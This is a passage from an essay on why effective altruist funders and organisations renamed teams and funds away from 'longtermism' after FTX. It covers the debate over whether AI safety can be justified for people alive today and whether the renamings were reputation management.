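Giving What We Can also renamed one of the cause areas it presents to donors, from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Michael Townsend, a researcher there, replied to Barnes that this "really was not based on PR". He explained that Giving What We Can thinks of a cause area as a group of causes that offers the best opportunities to donors with a variety of values. One donor might give to prevent catastrophes because she wants to protect future generations, and another because she thinks a disaster in the next few decades could easily kill people alive today. The new name was meant to include both. Townsend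 added that Giving What We Can would still recommend charities that made sense only to a longtermist.

Townsend's account is coherent. The new name admits more motives, but it also seems to exclude some work that "creating a better future" covered, such as research on how to stop a surviving civilisation from settling permanently on bad values, since that outcome is a trajectory change and only loosely a catastrophe. Townsend seems to have felt the difference himself. Speaking personally, he said he had noticed the movement's general retreat from longtermism, found it disappointing, and agreed that it had substantive implications for what people prioritise.

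Townsend said a large part of the motivation came from arguments in several forum posts, including *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*, which makes the argument Zabel had drafted in 2022. The two denials that publicity was the main reason are therefore not independent. Both organisations may have found the same argument convincing, and it circulated among people who read the same forum and often depended on the same funder.

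### Rethink Priorities

The research organisation Rethink Priorities made its name change before the others and kept the most of its old vocabulary. Its General Longtermism team started in early 2022, when money for large projects seemed plentiful, and spent much of that year looking for "longtermist megaprojects", which could use a lot of money and staff. In its strategy for April to October 2023, Rethink Priorities announced that it had renamed the team Existential Security, which it considered "slightly more descriptive" and closer to the team's focus on reducing existential risk.

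*The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy* (Snodin, 2023) uses the word "longtermist" often, though the team had just dropped it from its name. The team planned to spend 65% of its time supporting "longtermist entrepreneurship", which meant researching ideas for new organisations and finding founders to run them. Another 25% would go to strategic questions, starting with how to build the effective altruism movement. The team had no firm collective view on which longtermist priorities mattered most, but the new name was a fair description because the team had always worked on existential risk in practice.

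Snodin says the team abandoned megaprojects because of the funding situation after FTX, and it went from wanting to grow as fast as possible to planning for slower growth. He doesn't connect the team's name with FTX. The team used "longtermist" throughout a public strategy document, so it probably wasn't trying to hide its outlook, though a sceptic could point out that it was looking for outside entrepreneurs and had an obvious incentive to call itself something else.

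The group then moved to narrower subjects. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* describes it as launching projects to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI, especially through the governance of AI companies and American policy. Rethink Priorities later put the group's members and its own AI governance staff under a separate name. It also sponsors a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

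### Distance from effective altruism

Far fewer renamings moved away from effective altruism than from the word "longtermism". Open Philanthropy's recruitment team is the clear case, but even its September 2023 advertisement sought staff to make grants for effective altruism community building and university groups. In August 2024 the renamed team replaced its single call for outreach projects with two. One covered building capacity to address risks from transformative AI. The other was *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, whose full title also names effective altruism. A student group could still ask for money for effective altruism by name, but Open Philanthropy now handled the training of AI safety workers through a separate form.

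The Centre for Effective Altruism tried the new vocabulary for EA Global, its main conference series for committed members of the movement, and dropped it after a year. It limited the Bay Area event of 2–4 February 2024 to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). The organisers explained that most of their money came from funders who cared about those risks, notably the renamed Open Philanthropy team, and that people interested in AI safety had always dominated the Bay Area meetings. They considered the label "X-Risk", but most of the advisers they asked preferred "GCRs", which could also include nuclear and biological dangers that might not threaten humanity's whole future. When a member pointed out that people define the term in incompatible ways, the organisers answered with a list of topics: AI safety, biorisk, nuclear security, and general subjects such as community building.

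The organisers deliberately kept "EA" in the title. A new brand would have been expensive for an experiment, and they doubted that a "GCRs Global" would attract people who weren't already willing to come to EA Global, because they saw little work on catastrophic risk as a field outside effective altruism. They were more hopeful about an event for AI safety alone, because outsiders would recognise AI safety as a subject. So they thought the term "global catastrophic risks", which several funders had just adopted partly to reach beyond the movement, meant little to people outside it.

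The 2024 event drew 820 people. One complaint in the comments on the *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024* was that AI had crowded out the other risks. A reader suggested an AI safety event without the effective altruism brand, which might attract many more people. Harling (2025) announced in *EAG Bay Area* that the February 2025 conference would return to covering all causes. The Centre now wanted to build a community around effective altruism's principles, and a large majority of the 2024 attendees had said they would have come to an ordinary EA Global.

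While planning the 2024 conferences, the Centre's staff reported that some people working in Washington did not want one held there, partly because effective altruism had negative connotations in certain policy circles and a conference might draw unwanted attention to their work. Holding the conference elsewhere would meet their objection without renaming anything.

### Changes made for other reasons

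The Legal Priorities Project became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) because it had narrowed its work to AI. The change is not clear evidence of a retreat from longtermism, since the old name, though it dated from the movement's early years, contained neither "longtermism" nor "effective altruism". LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* recounts that the founders set out to identify the most important areas for legal research, looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, concluded that AI mattered most, and dropped everything else.

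The exact date of the renaming is uncertain. The group published its 2022 annual report under the old name on 2 May 2023, and a paper on AI chips under the new one in July 2024. Judged by who does what work, the change was substantive, and a group that had picked AI out of a long list of causes would have had good reason to make it even if FTX had never existed.

The move did take the organisation further from its origins. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School and gives the original mission as reducing existential risk and promoting "the flourishing of future generations". It also records nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, more than four times the amount from the next largest listed donor. LawAI's own history also begins at Harvard Law School but doesn't mention the group, future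 generations or the donors. Its mission is now "to promote security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". LawAI may well have left out that history deliberately, since it advises governments and works with people across political lines, but that is a separate question from why the founders chose AI.

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI programme changed its name from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Its title had never included "longtermism" either, though the programme had sat under that heading and later under Global Catastrophic Risks. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that because most of the funder's AI grants dealt with dangers, some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI, or technological progress in general. The funder described itself as strongly pro-technology, citing its support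 for scientific research and for policies to increase economic abundance.

This is the only renaming for which an organisation publicly gave its image as a main reason. Open Philanthropy wanted to stop being seen as hostile to technology, a reputation that by late 2025 may have hurt an AI funder more than any link to philosophers of the far future. It also thought that some of the best opportunities might lie in helping humanity reach the best outcomes from AI, which would fit badly in a programme named after risks. Two smaller reasons were that it is better to say what one is for than what one is against, and that the new name is shorter.

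Open Philanthropy changed nothing else at the time. It kept all its areas of grantmaking and its way of choosing grants, and the vast majority of the money would still go to preventing catastrophes. It made a consistent but more pointed announcement on LessWrong, where many readers think AI may well kill everyone. It assured them that its estimate of the danger had not changed, that it still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible", and that it still wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms.

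The LessWrong version also mentions an interest in work aimed at "better futures", not merely safe ones. This is close to what longtermists call trajectory change. The new name therefore covered a characteristic concern of longtermism that "global catastrophic risks" had de-emphasized, without bringing back the word "longtermism".

A month later the whole organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving. For most of its history it had worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. By early 2025 it was also running funds with other donors, including one of over $125 million against lead poisoning, but its communications director recalls in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that many outsiders still thought it was Good Ventures. The "Open" in the old name had referred partly to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with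 an expert, which the organisation had found hard to sustain as it grew. On the movement's forum, Coefficient Giving also mentioned journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI, and applicants who thought it was George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

None of these reasons involves longtermism, and they explain the change well enough. Asked whether its relationship to effective altruism would change, the organisation answered "Nope" and said it would keep funding the Centre for Effective Altruism. The change also retired one of the names from 2023, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and split that programme's work between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which took the grants for effective altruism. The team's members, structure and work stayed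 the same. In about two years, the people who recruit for AI safety had gone from a title with "longtermism" in it to one about catastrophic risks, and then to a fund named for AI.

### Names that stayed

Three well-known organizations kept "long-term" in their names. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds early-career researchers and outreach to people who might work on the long-term future, still had its name in April 2024, when Giving What We Can called it a compelling alternative to the renamed Longview fund. The Center on Long-Term Risk kept the name it had picked in 2020. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, still had its name in July 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* listed its funding under biosecurity and AI.

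One reader who replied to Barnes doubted that there was much of a shift, noting that the Long-Term Future Fund had survived while its global health counterpart had closed. That is a fair warning against reading a trend into a handful of names. But the four names that disappeared in 2023 all referred to longtermism, a moral doctrine that *What We Owe the Future* and the FTX scandal had recently made famous, and none of the three surviving names contains the word. "Long-term" is an ordinary adjective that pension funds and climate ministries also use, and the Center on Long-Term Risk had chosen it for its neutrality.

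Renaming an organisation also takes more work than renaming a team. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would have had to reintroduce itself to every official it dealt with, while Open Philanthropy needed only a footnote in a job advertisement to rename its team. The Long-Term Future Fund had another reason to keep its name. The people who launched the Longtermism Fund had described the Long-Term Future Fund as the choice for donors who already knew effective altruism and longtermism well, and those donors were the least likely to be put off by the name.

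## The view that AI safety never needed longtermism

The most charitable reading of the 2023 renamings is that funders and organisations dropped the word "longtermism" because it had never suited the work. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a few decades. Anyone who hopes to be alive then has a reason to care, whatever they think about people who will live in a million years. If that reason is enough to justify the money and careers that go into AI safety, "longtermism" was the wrong label for the field.

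Members of the movement argued publicly that AI safety didn't need longtermism before *What We Owe the Future* came out and FTX failed, so the argument can't have started as an excuse for distancing AI safety from either. It depends on how much good safety work does for people alive today, which anyone can at least roughly estimate.

### Nanda and Alexander

On 11 February 2022, Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, published a blog post about how effective altruists introduce their ideas to newcomers. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he argued that most of what the movement asks people to do can be justified by two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance.

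Nanda offered himself as an example. He worked full-time on AI safety but was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. He cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, and did not "really identify as a longtermist". He thought these disagreements with many of his colleagues made almost no difference to what he should do.

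He complained that introductory courses and conversations spent their time on moral philosophy. He reasoned that a newcomer will accept only so many strange ideas, so each extra claim risks losing them. The case for working on AI safety already depends on one strange claim, that AI might well kill everyone. Someone who believes it will probably want to help whether or not they care about the far future, while a committed longtermist who thinks AI is harmless will work on something else.

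Nanda estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, far above his threshold. He admitted that the philosophy he wanted to skip might matter much more to people who rejected both of his claims. One reader objected that people who accept longtermism have a reason to look harder at the evidence on extinction, so teaching it could make the strange claims easier to accept. Nanda partly agreed, and by the end of the exchange he was happy for courses to keep some longtermism, as long as they taught it after the risks and students knew they could work on the risks without it.

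The blogger Scott Alexander made the same argument more bluntly on the movement's forum on 6 April. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, Alexander (2022) noted that the term "long-termism" was spreading, citing the new FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. He pointed to a report by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. For people under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought it odd to start instead by asking them whether their descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do.

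Alexander also asked whether longtermists and people who think carefully about the next hundred years ever disagree about what to do. He constructed a case in which they would. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. Both options are worth 100 million lives if only those people count, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. Alexander thought that nobody is ever offered a certain way to lift a billion people out of poverty, and that he had included it only to make the two options equal.

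He acknowledged some real differences. A longtermist might pay for slightly faster economic growth that compounds over centuries, or for a gradual improvement in society's values. In practice, he rarely saw longtermists fund such work unless it also had effects in the near future, because most of them expected AI to transform or end civilisation within a century. He added that philosophers whose motive was longtermist should say so, and that his advice was for talking to everyone else.

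MacAskill replied while the press was covering his book. He thought that people should promote what they fundamentally care about, because the best means of achieving it can change. Campaigners who tell people to give up beef for their health may get them to eat more chicken, which is worse for animals. He feared something similar with AI. If progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined because they were afraid of dying would move on to other things, while longtermists would look for the next way to help future generations. Others might decide that AI could benefit them greatly and try to speed it up. He preferred to promote both ideas and see which caught on.

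Nanda answered that anyone who works on AI risk has to be persuaded about AI at some point, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He also worried that people who believed AI was dangerous would hear it presented as an abstract problem about 10^30 future people and conclude that the field was not for them.

### Zabel's argument

Claire Zabel ran the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment, so her view mattered more than a blogger's. She wrote *EA and Longtermism* in July 2022 as a memo for people going to a retreat, and published it with light editing in June 2023 (Zabel 2023). She acknowledged that Nanda and Alexander had made similar arguments. Alexander had read Nanda's post before writing his own, so the three arguments were not all independent. Zabel also explained how the field had acquired its vocabulary, and was interested in people whose motives had nothing to do with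 effective altruism.

According to Zabel, many of her colleagues had come to AI in stages. They first wanted to do as much good as possible, then came across arguments about the far future, and only then settled on existential risk. They had since recruited others by the same route. She asked what they would do if they forgot all this and learned that AI might soon threaten everyone. She doubted that they would start by teaching people effective altruism and longtermism, and thought they would simply try to convince people that the danger was large and close.

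Ten years earlier, she thought, the longer route had made more sense, because existential risks seemed less likely to arise soon and people needed an unusual moral view to prioritize them. Since then AI had improved quickly, more credible people had argued for taking alignment seriously, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made disasters easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could handle them badly. On this account, "longtermism" had once been a reasonable label but was now out of date, which is a weaker claim than saying AI safety never needed it.

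Zabel also thought the change would be more honest. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to effective altruism in general while expecting most of them to end up working on one particular problem. People who joined because they wanted to be good were often disappointed to find a movement preoccupied with AI. Much of the best work against poverty and factory farming comes from people with no interest in effective altruism, and she expected the same to be true of existential risk. She warned that her readers probably overrated the old vocabulary because it had worked on them and many owed their jobs and status to it.

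Zabel acknowledged the strongest evidence against her view, which was that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism. When she wrote the memo, she knew of few who had come because of existential risk alone. Some colleagues particularly wanted people with broad, altruistic values to help shape powerful technology. Others suggested recruiting directly for AI safety or biosecurity rather than for existential risk in general. Zabel thought people should do some of that too, but expected a broader label to help explain the background. She also accepted that effective altruism and existential risk reduction could have different priorities. For example, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and might conflict with it.

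The replies focused on flexibility. A commenter called OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had decided to stop explaining their general principles because some charities were so effective, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. He broadly agreed with Zabel, but said he was raising the objection partly because people have an incentive not to disagree with a funder. Jelle Donders argued that an effective altruist will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but someone recruited only to reduce existential risk may not notice when it stops being one.

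### The arithmetic for people alive today

Nanda and Alexander both assumed that AI safety is worth the cost even if only present people count. Alexander roughly estimated that lowering the chance of apocalypse by one in a million would be worth about 7,000 lives, which charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save for $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better.

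GiveWell's current figures allow a more careful version. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for malaria nets. At $4,500 per life, $1 billion saves about 222,000 lives. The same money spent on AI safety would save as many of the 8 billion people alive today, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.0028 percentage points, or about one chance in 36,000 (222,000 divided by 8 billion).

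If saving a life costs $3,500 or $5,500 instead, the break-even point moves only to 0.0036 or 0.0023 percentage points. How much a billion dollars would change the risk from AI is much more uncertain.

Two days before MacAskill's book came out in the United States, the forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate the cost of saving a life through AI safety spending in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He was suspicious that people who valued future generations equally and people who ignored them were getting the same advice. He used an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%, and assumed thirty years of spending and a total risk of 10%, a figure he took from Toby Ord. One per cent of 10% is 0.1 percentage points, so $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation, or one for every $375.

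The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, using $4,500 a life for GiveWell's charities.

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Present lives saved, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion removes one percentage point of risk | 0.1 | 8 million | $125 |
| Lifland's estimate for AI | 0.033 | 2.7 million | $375 |
| $1 billion removes 0.01 points | 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
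| Lifland's estimate, but with a total AI risk of 1% | 0.0033 | 267,000 | $3,750 |
| Break-even with GiveWell's charities | 0.0028 | 222,000 | $4,500 |
| $100 billion removes 0.1 points | 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |

Nanda's 1% threshold is close to the break-even point with malaria nets. If the total risk from AI is 1% and Lifland is right about how much of it money can remove, AI safety saves present lives only slightly more cheaply than nets do. At Nanda's own estimate of 10–20%, it saves them at least twelve times more cheaply. Someone who accepts only the 1% minimum therefore has a reason to take AI safety seriously, but hardly a reason to put it ahead of everything else.

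Most of these assumptions are guesses. The first and last rows come from readers of Nanda's post, whose estimates differed by a factor of 100. The $1 billion for 0.01 points is the most that Linch Zhang proposed a fund should pay. One reader of Lifland's post pointed out that proposing a price does not show that anyone can deliver at that price. Zhang said that much of his thinking came from an afternoon of relatively clear thought and perhaps a few more days of less clear thought.

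Diminishing returns are the most serious problem for the present-people case. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours thought the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected tens of billions to follow, with returns on further donations 10 to 100 times lower. On Lifland's estimate, AI safety becomes less cost-effective than malaria nets if its returns fall more than twelvefold, and almost all of Todd's range is beyond that point. Todd concluded that a donor who cared only about present people could easily prefer the nets. He still did not think the case for spending on existential risk needed strong longtermism, because ordinary morality gives some weight to future generations.

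Some of those who would fund the work also had doubts. Luke Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, thought the risk from AI was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects available to fund, and Lifland noted that Alexander Berger was sceptical too. Moskovitz was less persuaded by Lifland's objection, tweeting that being "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people did not seem a decisive argument, and that biosecurity work would also bring plenty of health benefits.

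The comparison slightly understates AI safety's advantage because GiveWell's figures are averages over past grants, and saving lives gets more expensive once the cheapest opportunities have been funded. GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, so another billion all at once would probably save fewer than 222,000 lives. But GiveWell (2017) warns that limited information makes many of its estimates extremely rough, even though they are based on trials and on what charities actually spent. In 2011 its staff found that errors had put one published estimate from a standard reference work on global health off by a factor of about 100. AI safety's twelvefold advantage is based on guesses, so it could easily disappear.

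Another reader pointed out to Lifland that present people also age and die. Over thirty years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the people alive today will die of other causes, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. This effect is small compared with the others, and it shrinks if the danger comes sooner. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive sooner therefore strengthen the case based on present people, which fits Zabel's explanation that such forecasts had made her favour the language of catastrophic risk.

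Most people's concern extends at least to their grandchildren. The reader who supposed that cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion also counted the next seven generations, which lowered the cost per life from $12,500 to $1,780. Seven generations cover a couple of centuries, a tiny part of the future that longtermists have in mind. The reader still considered the estimate too uncertain to show that people should change careers. Nanda replied that careers are a separate question, because money is hard to turn into good safety research and someone who can do the research should not judge it by what a donation would buy.

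The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that government spending to reduce existential risk would pass an ordinary American cost-benefit test, based on what the government will pay to save American lives. Lifland accepted this but thought it irrelevant for effective altruists, because they should hold AI safety to a higher standard and compare it with the best opportunity anywhere in the world.

The arithmetic can also be used to argue against caution. Long after Nanda's post, a reader supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that pausing its development for ten years would halve it. The pause would save about 80 million present lives on average. But if advanced AI would otherwise have cured most diseases and ageing, the delay would cause about 68 million deaths a year, or 680 million in total. Nanda broadly agreed that long pauses look much worse to people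 who are not longtermists. He doubted that a pause would happen without much stronger evidence of danger, and said that most of what the field wants, such as more safety research and better monitoring of AI systems, involves a much smaller trade-off.

The reader's calculation generously assumes that AI would prevent practically every death, and its result depends heavily on the 2% figure. At Nanda's estimate of 10–20%, halving the risk would save between 400 million and 800 million people alive today, which is close to the number who would die because of the pause even under that assumption.

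### Barnes and Vanessa

Barnes criticised the renamings in November 2023 and doubted that the case for the work holds without longtermism. He guessed that if only current generations counted, reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe is so hard to influence. He said he had not done the calculation, but he wondered why effective altruists still gave to global health and animal charities if it did favour work on catastrophic risk.

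A commenter called Vanessa objected to his description of the change as publicity because it implied that the people doing the work were all longtermists who used other language only for outsiders. She worked on technical AI safety without being a longtermist, and she expected more people like her to join the field. Barnes asked whether she meant that an impartial altruist who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by donating to AI safety than to animals or global health. He asked about donations to set aside the question of which jobs suit which people. Vanessa said yes, and added that people who are not impartial also have a reason to care, since a disaster that killed most of humanity would kill most of whichever group they favour.

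Vanessa gave no figures, but Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project, which advises funders, had rough calculations. He reported that even over ten years, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat for a donor willing to act on averages with wide uncertainty. He thought people had misunderstood GiveWell, which looks for the best programmes among those with strong evidence. Once a donor drops that requirement, many less certain projects can compete with malaria nets.

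Moss left animals out of his comparison, so he did not answer Barnes's doubt about them. Lifland included them, and estimated that the equivalent of one human life costs $450 to save through animal welfare and $375 through AI safety. The difference is too small to be meaningful, and it depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a person's. For donors who care about farmed animals, the present-people case for AI safety is at best as strong as the case for animal welfare. It is stronger for donors who count only humans, but still not secure.

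Partial motives, such as concern for oneself and one's family, better explain why people might support AI safety than why they would work on it. A researcher who lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million does a great deal for humanity but raises their own chance of survival by only the same amount. Lifland thought that someone who cared only about themselves and their family would do better to enjoy the time they had.

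Vanessa's claim about who works in the field was better supported. She and Nanda show that "longtermist" misdescribed at least some of the people doing technical work. But the label was accurate for Karnofsky, who had supported work on catastrophic risks largely for the sake of future generations. Nobody in the discussion knew how many people in the field were longtermists. Nanda suspected that many who called themselves longtermists doubted the philosophy and were deferring to what they thought was the movement's consensus, but a reader of his post had never met a professional who said so.

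People outside the movement had also found the label odd. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in August 2022 that it confused him, since most longtermists seemed to think the danger from AI was very near. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the same complaint in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring, and wrote that curbing existential risk seemed important without any "big philosophy ideas". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended the label in reply to Altman. He argued that AI might kill everyone within fifty years, but that on the longtermist view most of the harm would be the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

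### Whether "it could kill you" misleads

If longtermists think that most of the harm lies in the lost future, they may be giving newcomers a reason that is not their own when they warn that a disaster could kill them. A commenter called Arepo made this objection in reply to Barnes, who had suggested that dropping "longtermism" for publicity was somewhat deceptive. Arepo thought the earlier arguments by Nanda and Alexander were worse. Telling people that a disaster might kill them and everyone they know is "very misleading", he wrote, if the speaker takes seriously only disasters that kill everyone. By his reading of the research, effective altruists stop treating a catastrophe as existential once more than about 0.01% of people, or 800,000, survive. A plague that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave ten times that many survivors, so it would not count as existential, even though a listener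 would have only a one in a thousand chance of surviving it.

This criticism is hard to apply to Nanda. He wrote in his original post that the distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation matters a lot to longtermists but less to him, and that preventing a collapse seemed to him a worthy goal for his life. When a reader warned that his approach might lead people to work on preventing pandemics that killed billions but did not permanently derail civilisation, he said he would be "pretty fine with that". Alexander's case is less clear. He had argued that the two outlooks rarely disagree in practice, but he told Lifland that whatever longtermism he had came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths.

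The objection applies better to a committed longtermist who borrows their words, and more to some dangers than to others. Lifland cited the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people on average but usually not be an existential catastrophe. He calculated that preventing one might cost about $1,250 for each life saved. Someone moved by the thought of dying with everyone they know should care about that war almost as much as about extinction. A longtermist who makes that appeal and then passes over nuclear war is being misleading. With AI, the difference between preventing mass death and preventing extinction is smaller because, as Zhang noted, the usual scenarios kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

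Arepo read Zabel as doing the same, since she wrote about how best to bring people to the problem and did not propose taking lesser catastrophes more seriously. Her memo partly supports this reading, because it addresses people who already put existential risk first and discusses what to tell others. But she believed the message about present danger was true, and worried about the honesty of the old approach. Arepo welcomed the new focus on global catastrophic risk if organisations meant it, because he thought longtermists had neglected disasters short of extinction.

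Lifland had already suggested a way to avoid the problem. He agreed that a conversation should start with the danger and leave the word "longtermism" until later. He thought the speaker should then say openly that the risks are fairly close, and that part of the reason to prioritise them is the long future humanity could have if it avoids them. He expected most people to recognise the idea from climate change, which they already worry about partly for the sake of people not yet born.

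## The view that the change was reputation management

AI safety may well be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, but funders could still have dropped the word "longtermism" for another reason. The least flattering explanation is that they still believed in longtermism but stopped mentioning it because the word had become embarrassing. Members of the movement and outside critics have both accused the organisations of something like this, calling the change cosmetic and, in some cases, dishonest.

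### Barnes on motive and honesty

In November 2023 Barnes guessed that worry about publicity explained almost all of the shift, though he described himself as "pretty uncertain" and only mildly against the shift. His evidence was the new names, Zabel's essay, and conversations with people who worked on catastrophic risks. None of this shows why anyone chose the names. He seems to have inferred the motive from how fast the change happened and how little was said about it. The movement had promoted longtermism loudly when *What We Owe the Future* came out, and little more than a year later it was "essentially disowning the word" and hardly acknowledged doing so.

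His charge of dishonesty depends on a general rule that it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and aren't open about that. He applied the rule only to people who changed their wording purely for marketing while their longtermist motives stayed the same, so the charge fails if he guessed their motives wrong.

Even if the guess was right, people can sometimes honestly give a reason that matters more to their listeners than to themselves. Staff at a cycling charity who care mostly about climate change can tell a city council that bike lanes reduce traffic, as long as they believe it and don't hide their other reason when a councillor asks. A longtermist funder would likewise have to believe that work on catastrophic risk is worth the money for people alive today. Barnes doubted that it was, so the new wording looked worse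 to him than it would to someone who believed it.

The organisations also disclosed more than his complaint suggests. Open Philanthropy mentioned its recruitment team's old name when it introduced the new one, and Giving What We Can kept describing the Longtermism Fund in longtermist terms after it was renamed. Longview's closing notice fits the complaint better, because it leaves out the fund's original name.

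David Moss of Rethink Priorities (not Ian David Moss, who joined the same discussion) questioned whether the new wording was better publicity than the old. He knew of no study that had compared the two, and Rethink Priorities' tests of messages for other organisations had often produced surprising results. Rethink Priorities was seeking funding to run such a study. If organisations did change their names to improve their image, they probably did so on a hunch.

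Another reader, Stephen Clare, suggested that the movement talk about "caring for future generations". He thought the phrase had warm associations and would appeal to environmentalists, and it keeps the distinction between a disaster that humanity recovers from and one that it doesn't. An organisation that only wanted a friendlier name for an unchanged belief could have used it. Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can chose a term that leaves out future generations, perhaps because they wanted distance from the idea as well as the word, or perhaps because their concern had always been the risks themselves.

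The commenter Arepo thought the abrupt change was just as much a sign that the movement had been wrong to focus on longtermism in the first place. He was uncomfortable with the promotion of MacAskill's book, especially since MacAskill was then a trustee of the charity that was doing so much for his career. He named two others who had publicly objected to the artificial support for the book, the journalist Kelsey Piper and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. If they were right, the book's promotion in 2022 was the publicity exercise, and some of what followed was people going back to the way they had talked before.

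### People who call themselves "EA adjacent"

Individuals have distanced themselves from effective altruism too. After FTX failed, some people working on AI safety began to call themselves "EA adjacent", meaning they shared ideas and colleagues with the movement but did not belong to it.

In March 2025 the magazine Wired asked Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, about their connection to effective altruism. Amodei said that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and that the term seemed a bit outdated. Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Wired pointed out that Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, and that Askell used to be married to MacAskill. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their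 connection to EA*, the pseudonymous forum member burner2 (2025) complained that the two seemed to be suggesting there was little connection.

Wired printed short extracts from longer conversations, which makes the remarks hard to judge. Askell's could be literally true, since a company can employ many effective altruists without being an effective altruist organisation. One forum member noted that she displays her Giving What We Can membership prominently on her own website, which would be odd if she were hiding her past. Amodei's claim not to be an expert on effective altruism is harder to defend, because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell.

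In a later profile, Amodei compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology" without having a political affiliation. It also reported that she and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, had given money through GiveWell in their twenties but had never publicly called themselves effective altruists. If so, she had no label to drop after FTX. Some forum readers thought she had become more candid, while others thought she had found a better way to say the same thing after people laughed at the Wired remarks.

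Another forum essay used the Wired quotations to argue that FTX had traumatised the movement. Its author pointed out that people like Askell had seen a student club grow into a worldwide movement with more than $40 billion behind it, and had then lost over half the money and their best-known donor within days. The author argued that they concluded everyone blamed them, although most outsiders had barely heard of effective altruism and had paid more attention to Bankman-Fried's business and private life. In the author's view, they then gave evasive answers out of fear, which did more harm than the truth would have, because people who ask about someone's ties to the movement usually know about them already.

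The author objected to people denying the connection when asked, but not to their leaving the forum, dropping the term or talking about AI safety in ordinary language. By that standard, Open Philanthropy did nothing wrong when it renamed its teams, since it named the old team alongside the new one.

Readers of the essay offered other explanations:

- Some members felt that the movement's leaders had betrayed them, either by ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried or by failing to notice what he was doing.
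- The label covers factions with very different cultures, and outsiders usually know only one of them. A reader compared it to calling oneself a Christian in front of somebody who has met only Mormons.
- More people from the movement now work near political and commercial power, where they have tactical reasons to avoid saying what they think.
- Anthropic's staff disagree with many effective altruists about AI. Much of the movement still asks whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, and Anthropic is trying to.
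- Some people had always avoided the label. One British reader said that many people working on the movement's causes had not called themselves effective altruists before 2020.

The last two explanations have nothing to do with FTX, and the disagreement about AI is a good reason for Anthropic's staff in particular to keep their distance. Bankman-Fried had also invested in Anthropic, which gave the company a stronger reason than most to avoid the association. One reader admitted being unable to tell what their own motive was. They might believe they played down the connection to effective altruism so that a listener would take AI safety seriously, when the real reason was that effective altruism had become unfashionable.

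All of this concerns the label "effective altruist" and what people say about themselves. This makes it more believable that an organisation would choose its words with FTX in mind, but nobody in these discussions said why Open Philanthropy or Longview had dropped "longtermism".

### The charge of strategic ambiguity

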